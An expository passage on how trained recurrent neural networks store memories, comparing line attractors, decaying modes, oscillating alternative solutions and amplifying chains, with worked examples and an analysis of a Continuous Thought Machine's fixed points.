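Solutions vary more between networks on other tasks. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) found that networks with identical training settings reached qualitatively different solutions, which fell into a handful of classes.

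### One neutral mode or many decaying ones

Among the networks that integrated a cued signal, the vanilla networks used a single mode with an eigenvalue of 1, while the gated networks used many more modes, with eigenvalues near 1.

Some of this difference is built into the gates. A UGRNN updates its state by

$$h_t = g\,h_{t-1} + (1-g)\,c_t,$$

where $c_t$ is a newly computed value. If the gate $g$ is constant and the same for every unit, each eigenvalue $\mu$ of the derivative of $c_t$ with respect to $h_{t-1}$ becomes $g + (1-g)\mu$. With $g = 0.95$, every real $\mu$ between −1 and 1 ends up between 0.90 and 1. Such a network has many slow modes whatever it has learned.

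Counting eigenvalues doesn't establish that the extra modes matter, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues removed modes from the linear equations one at a time, starting with the smallest eigenvalue, and recalculated the response to an input of size 1. One mode was enough to reproduce the integration in the vanilla networks, but the gated networks needed more.

Several decaying modes can together approximate a neutral mode for a limited time. In the invented example below, an input enters two modes with eigenvalues 0.98 and 0.95, and the readout weights them by 2.5 and −1.5.

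| Steps later | Slower mode | Faster mode | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | −1.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 2.04 | −0.90 | 1.14 |
| 20 | 1.67 | −0.54 | 1.13 |
| 29 | 1.39 | −0.34 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 0.33 | −0.01 | 0.32 |

In the 2019 study, the contribution stays within about 15% of its starting value over a 30-step trial. An analyst who kept only modes with eigenvalues above 0.99 would conclude that the network can't integrate, while one who kept only the slower mode would expect the contribution to fall by almost half.

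### A sentiment network that oscillates

The clearest exception among the sentiment networks is the vanilla network trained on Yelp reviews, which has an unstable oscillation that Maheswaranathan and colleagues call "another solution". Its accuracy was only 0.4 points below that of the bag-of-words model, so the oscillation can't have lowered accuracy much.

An eigenvalue of magnitude 1.02 would multiply the oscillation's amplitude by 32 over 175 words. Saturating units would limit this growth, so the state may end up moving in a loop. A search for slow points could then find the point at the centre of the loop, as it did in Sussillo and Barak's sine-wave network.

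A plot of time constants can hide the problem, because magnitudes of 0.98 and 1.02 both give about 50 steps.

The paper doesn't establish whether the oscillation carries part of the count or merely accompanies it. One could test this by projecting out the plane of the oscillation at every step and measuring the loss of accuracy. If accuracy stayed the same, the network would have to store the count elsewhere, possibly on an ordinary line attractor.

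### Training a network to avoid the usual solution

Qian and Pehlevan (2025) deliberately looked for other solutions in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*. They first trained 40 ordinary networks to integrate one of two noisy signals, using ten seeds at each of four scales of initial weights. All 40 developed the usual two lines of slow points, one for each cue.

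They then trained a new network with a penalty for resembling an ordinary one. Let the rows of $Y$ be the ordinary network's activity at different moments, and the rows of $X$ the new network's activity at the same moments. The penalty is the share of $Y$ that a linear map can predict from $X$:

$$r^2 = 1 - \min_M \frac{\|XM - Y\|^2}{\|Y\|^2}.$$

Before computing the similarity between networks, Qian and Pehlevan removed the component of each network's activity that affects its output. Two networks that give the same answers must agree on that component, so penalising that agreement would make the task harder to learn. They then trained a third network (alt-2) in the same way to differ from both the first network and the second (alt-1).

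The penalty measures how well the new network predicts the ordinary one. If the new network copied the usual solution in a few dimensions and filled the rest with strong, irrelevant noise, the copied dimensions would still predict the ordinary network perfectly, and the penalty would be 1. If the penalty instead measured how well the ordinary network predicts the new one, it would be only about 0.001 with 3 copied dimensions and 3,200 recorded moments.

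Both alternative networks oscillated. Their activity did not move along slow points, and their fixed points were unstable, with complex eigenvalues. Only the ordinary network had neutral modes at its fixed points. In alt-1, the two contexts differed in the shape of their trajectories rather than in the region of state space they occupied. A linear decoder could identify the context reliably in ordinary networks, but alt-1 required a nonlinear decoder for similar accuracy.

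A small system shows how a memory can persist without any neutral mode at a fixed point. Let a state circle the origin, with distance $r$ and angle $\varphi$:

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = r(1 - r^2), \qquad \frac{d\varphi}{dt} = 1 + u.$$

The only fixed point is the origin, where the eigenvalues $1 \pm i$ describe growth and rotation. Neither is close to 0, the neutral value in continuous time. But the state settles onto the circle $r = 1$, where an input $u$ shifts the angle permanently. The difference between this angle and that of a second oscillator that receives no input is the integral of $u$. Qian and Pehlevan mention a similar theory of memory in the relative timing of oscillations, though they don't establish that their networks work this way. This couldn't be the whole mechanism in the cue task, because the networks had to report the running total through a linear readout at every step, and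 the difference between two angles isn't a linear function of the state.

That requirement does imply something neutral, just not necessarily at a fixed point. Suppose that, without new evidence, the output stays constant throughout some region of states, so that $w \cdot F(h, 0) = w \cdot h$. Differentiating gives

$$w^\top J^{\text{rec}} = w^\top.$$

If the output is preserved throughout a region of state space, the readout vector is a left eigenvector of the Jacobian with eigenvalue 1 at every state in that region, even if the state keeps moving. If the Jacobians at the fixed points don't have this eigenvector, the fixed points can't lie in such a region. Multiplying the Jacobians along the path of a real trial, as for the ReLU units that kept switching linear regions, still gives the first-order effect of an input on the answer.

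### How well the alternatives work

The ordinary networks usually did better under the conditions used in training, but on the cue task alt-2 was moderately more accurate when the signals were very noisy, and it also worked on longer trials. On a task with three binary memories, alt-2 was again moderately better under strong noise, but both alternative networks made slight output errors that the ordinary network didn't.

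On a third task, the networks had to remember an angle through a delay. Ordinary networks stored it on a ring of fixed points, while in alt-1 the direction that encoded the angle rotated during the delay. Alt-1 did much better than the ordinary networks when noise was high and the delay took up a large share of the trial, but worse when the delay was short. Alt-2 never did better than the ordinary networks.

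These results show that the alternatives are distinct from the usual solution. They are only weak evidence that oscillating networks generalise better, because the study tested just two alternatives per task under many conditions, and the better one wasn't always the same. Qian and Pehlevan acknowledge that the ordinary networks' stable linear codes more closely match recordings from animals performing similar tasks.

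Their main conclusion is that ordinary training is biased towards simple solutions, so many networks that agree may represent only one hypothesis. The 1,000 networks that Pagan and colleagues trained on the cue task are another example, as they clustered in one corner of the space of possible mechanisms. The task permits other solutions, but training reached them only with an explicit penalty.

### Why ordinary training favours a line

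In *KPFlow*, Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) study this bias, which they call "dynamic collapse". They split the effect of gradient descent into a part that describes how disturbances spread through time and a part that describes how weight changes alter the dynamics. The second part limited the changes to a few dimensions in all their tests, including those with large starting weights.

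In a follow-up, *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (October 2026) derive the preferred solution for a simpler task, in which a linear network receives one number and must reproduce it after a delay. If the only aim is to keep the weights small and the delay is long enough, the best network has a single mode that hardly decays, as in a line attractor. Gradient descent from small starting weights finds a similar solution without an explicit penalty on weight size.

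The need to keep activity small favours a chain of units that passes a number along and amplifies it just before it is needed. The table compares three simplified discrete-time designs that store the number 1 for ten steps. In the amplifying chain, each link doubles the value, so an input weight of 1/1,024 gives an output of 1.

| Design | Largest eigenvalue | Sum of squared recurrent weights | Sum of squared activity | Output error from an early disturbance of 0.01 |
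|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit that keeps its value | 1 | 1 | 11 | 0.01 |
| Chain of 11 units | 0 | 10 | 11 | 0.01 |
| Amplifying chain of 11 units | 0 | 40 | 1.3 | 10.24 |

The amplifying chain uses far less activity but is extremely sensitive to noise. The reason is general. Let $x_t$ be the activity that an input of 1 produces, and let $q_t$ be the vector whose dot product with a disturbance at time $t$ gives the change in the final output. In a linear network, $q_t \cdot x_t = 1$ throughout the delay, because the activity already present must produce an output of 1. Small activity therefore requires a large $q_t$. For a delay of length $\tau$, Qian and Pehlevan obtain

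$$E_x E_q \geq \tau^2,$$

where $E_x$ and $E_q$ are the integrals of the squared lengths of the two vectors over time.

The vector $q_t$ extends the selection vector to networks without a neutral mode. If the Jacobian has a full set of eigenvectors, $q_t$ equals $\sum_a \lambda_a^k (w \cdot r_a)\,\ell_a$ with $k$ steps left. When only one integration mode remains, the sum is a constant multiple of $\ell_1$. In a chain, $q_t$ points at a different unit on every step, so no single selection vector exists.

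Looking for the directions with the most variance wouldn't show how the amplifying chain works either. The last unit accounts for three quarters of the squared activity, but disturbing the first unit affects the output most.

A chain of 175 units can also accumulate evidence. If the readout gives every unit a weight of 1, the chain sums the last 175 inputs exactly, although all its eigenvalues are 0. An analyst who looked for neutral modes would conclude that the network has no memory. The chain's squared recurrent weights sum to 174, compared with 1 for a single accumulating unit, so a penalty on the weights strongly favours the single unit.

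The preference for low activity also affected nonlinear networks. With a strong weight penalty, tanh networks stored one of two values at stable fixed points. When the weight penalty became small enough relative to the activity penalty, those points disappeared, and the networks produced a timed sequence of activity instead. Networks trained with noise and an intermediate balance between the two penalties best reproduced several features of recordings from mouse motor cortex. But these tasks require remembering a single item, so the study doesn't show which solution the same penalties would favour for a long stream of evidence.

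*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes a way to move a trained network through weight space along directions in which the task error barely changes. Undirected walks from a 64-unit network with three binary memories produced networks about as different as independently trained ones. Walks steered towards greater differences produced networks that differed more, with smaller changes to the weights.

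### A fixed point that moves at every tick

*Continuous Thought Machines* (Darlow, Regan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Continuous Thought Machine, which is a boundary case because it can classify still images. A separate vision network extracts the image features once. At each internal update, or tick, the machine selects which of those features to attend to. Later ticks can draw on different parts of the image, but no new image arrives.

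*Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* examines a trained version with 4,096 neurons and 50 ticks, which classified 72% of a sample of 1,000 images correctly. The machine's answer is a linear readout of its synchronisation memory, rather than of the neurons' current activity directly. This memory consists of running averages of the products of activity in selected pairs of neurons.

To find a fixed point, the analysis holds this memory, the image features and each neuron's recent history constant, and applies the update repeatedly. The iteration converged for 3,055 of 3,072 combinations of image and tick. When the machine runs normally, the memory changes at every tick, which moves the fixed point before the state can reach it.

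The state's distance from the fixed point reveals how much it remembers. In one dimension, suppose that the fixed point moves by $d$ per tick and each update shrinks the state's distance from it to a fraction $\lambda$. If the state trails the current fixed point by a steady distance $D$, an update reduces this to $\lambda D$, and the fixed point then moves another $d$ away. Therefore

$$D = \lambda D + d, \qquad D = \frac{d}{1 - \lambda}.$$

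At $\lambda = 0.99$, the state would trail by 100 ticks' worth of movement. The machine's spectral radius (its largest eigenvalue magnitude) has a median of about 0.15. At that value, the formula predicts that the state lags by 1.18 ticks and that its distance to the previous fixed point is 15% of its distance to the current one. The measured distances were 5.9 to the previous fixed point and 41.4 to the current one, a ratio of 14%, so the neurons' activity keeps almost no memory of its own.

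Most of this rapid forgetting comes from the model's design. The spectral radius was already small before the recurrent part was trained, with a median of 0.05 in a fully untrained model and 0.24 in one where only the vision network was trained. Training had a larger effect on non-normality. The largest factor by which one update can stretch a displacement was about 7 times the spectral radius when the recurrent part was untrained, and about 23 times in the trained model. Eigenvalues alone do not reveal this brief amplification, and its function is still unknown.

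An analyst who looked for neutral modes only in the neurons would also miss both places where the machine stores its past. One is the rolling history of each neuron's recent inputs, which works like the chain of units with eigenvalues of 0. The other is the synchronisation memory. In this version, the averages hardly decay over 50 ticks, so a running total $m$ for neurons $i$ and $j$ follows

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + z_i z_j,$$

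where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the neurons' activities. The derivative of the new total with respect to the old one is 1. The pairs used for the answer don't feed back into the neurons, so including their totals in the hidden state would add about 8,200 neutral modes to the Jacobian.

Those modes wouldn't establish that the machine accumulates evidence, because they follow from how the memory works. Shuffling the order in which the memory received the states left the final accuracy at 72%, as expected of an average. Freezing the state after the fourth tick, so that the memory kept adding the same one, made the machine more certain than usual by the end but reduced its accuracy from 73% to 28%. The memory therefore needs a variety of states to produce accurate answers.

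Certainty can rise without evidence building up. The gradual rise disappeared when the overall size of the output scores was held constant, so *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* attributes most of it to an increasing gain, which enlarges the differences between the scores. In a separate test with 50 classes, a linear decoder identified the class from the first tick's fixed point with 82% accuracy, and its accuracy peaked at about 86% by the sixth tick. Later ticks still matter for some images, since the machine's answer at the eighth tick differed from its final answer in 18% of cases.
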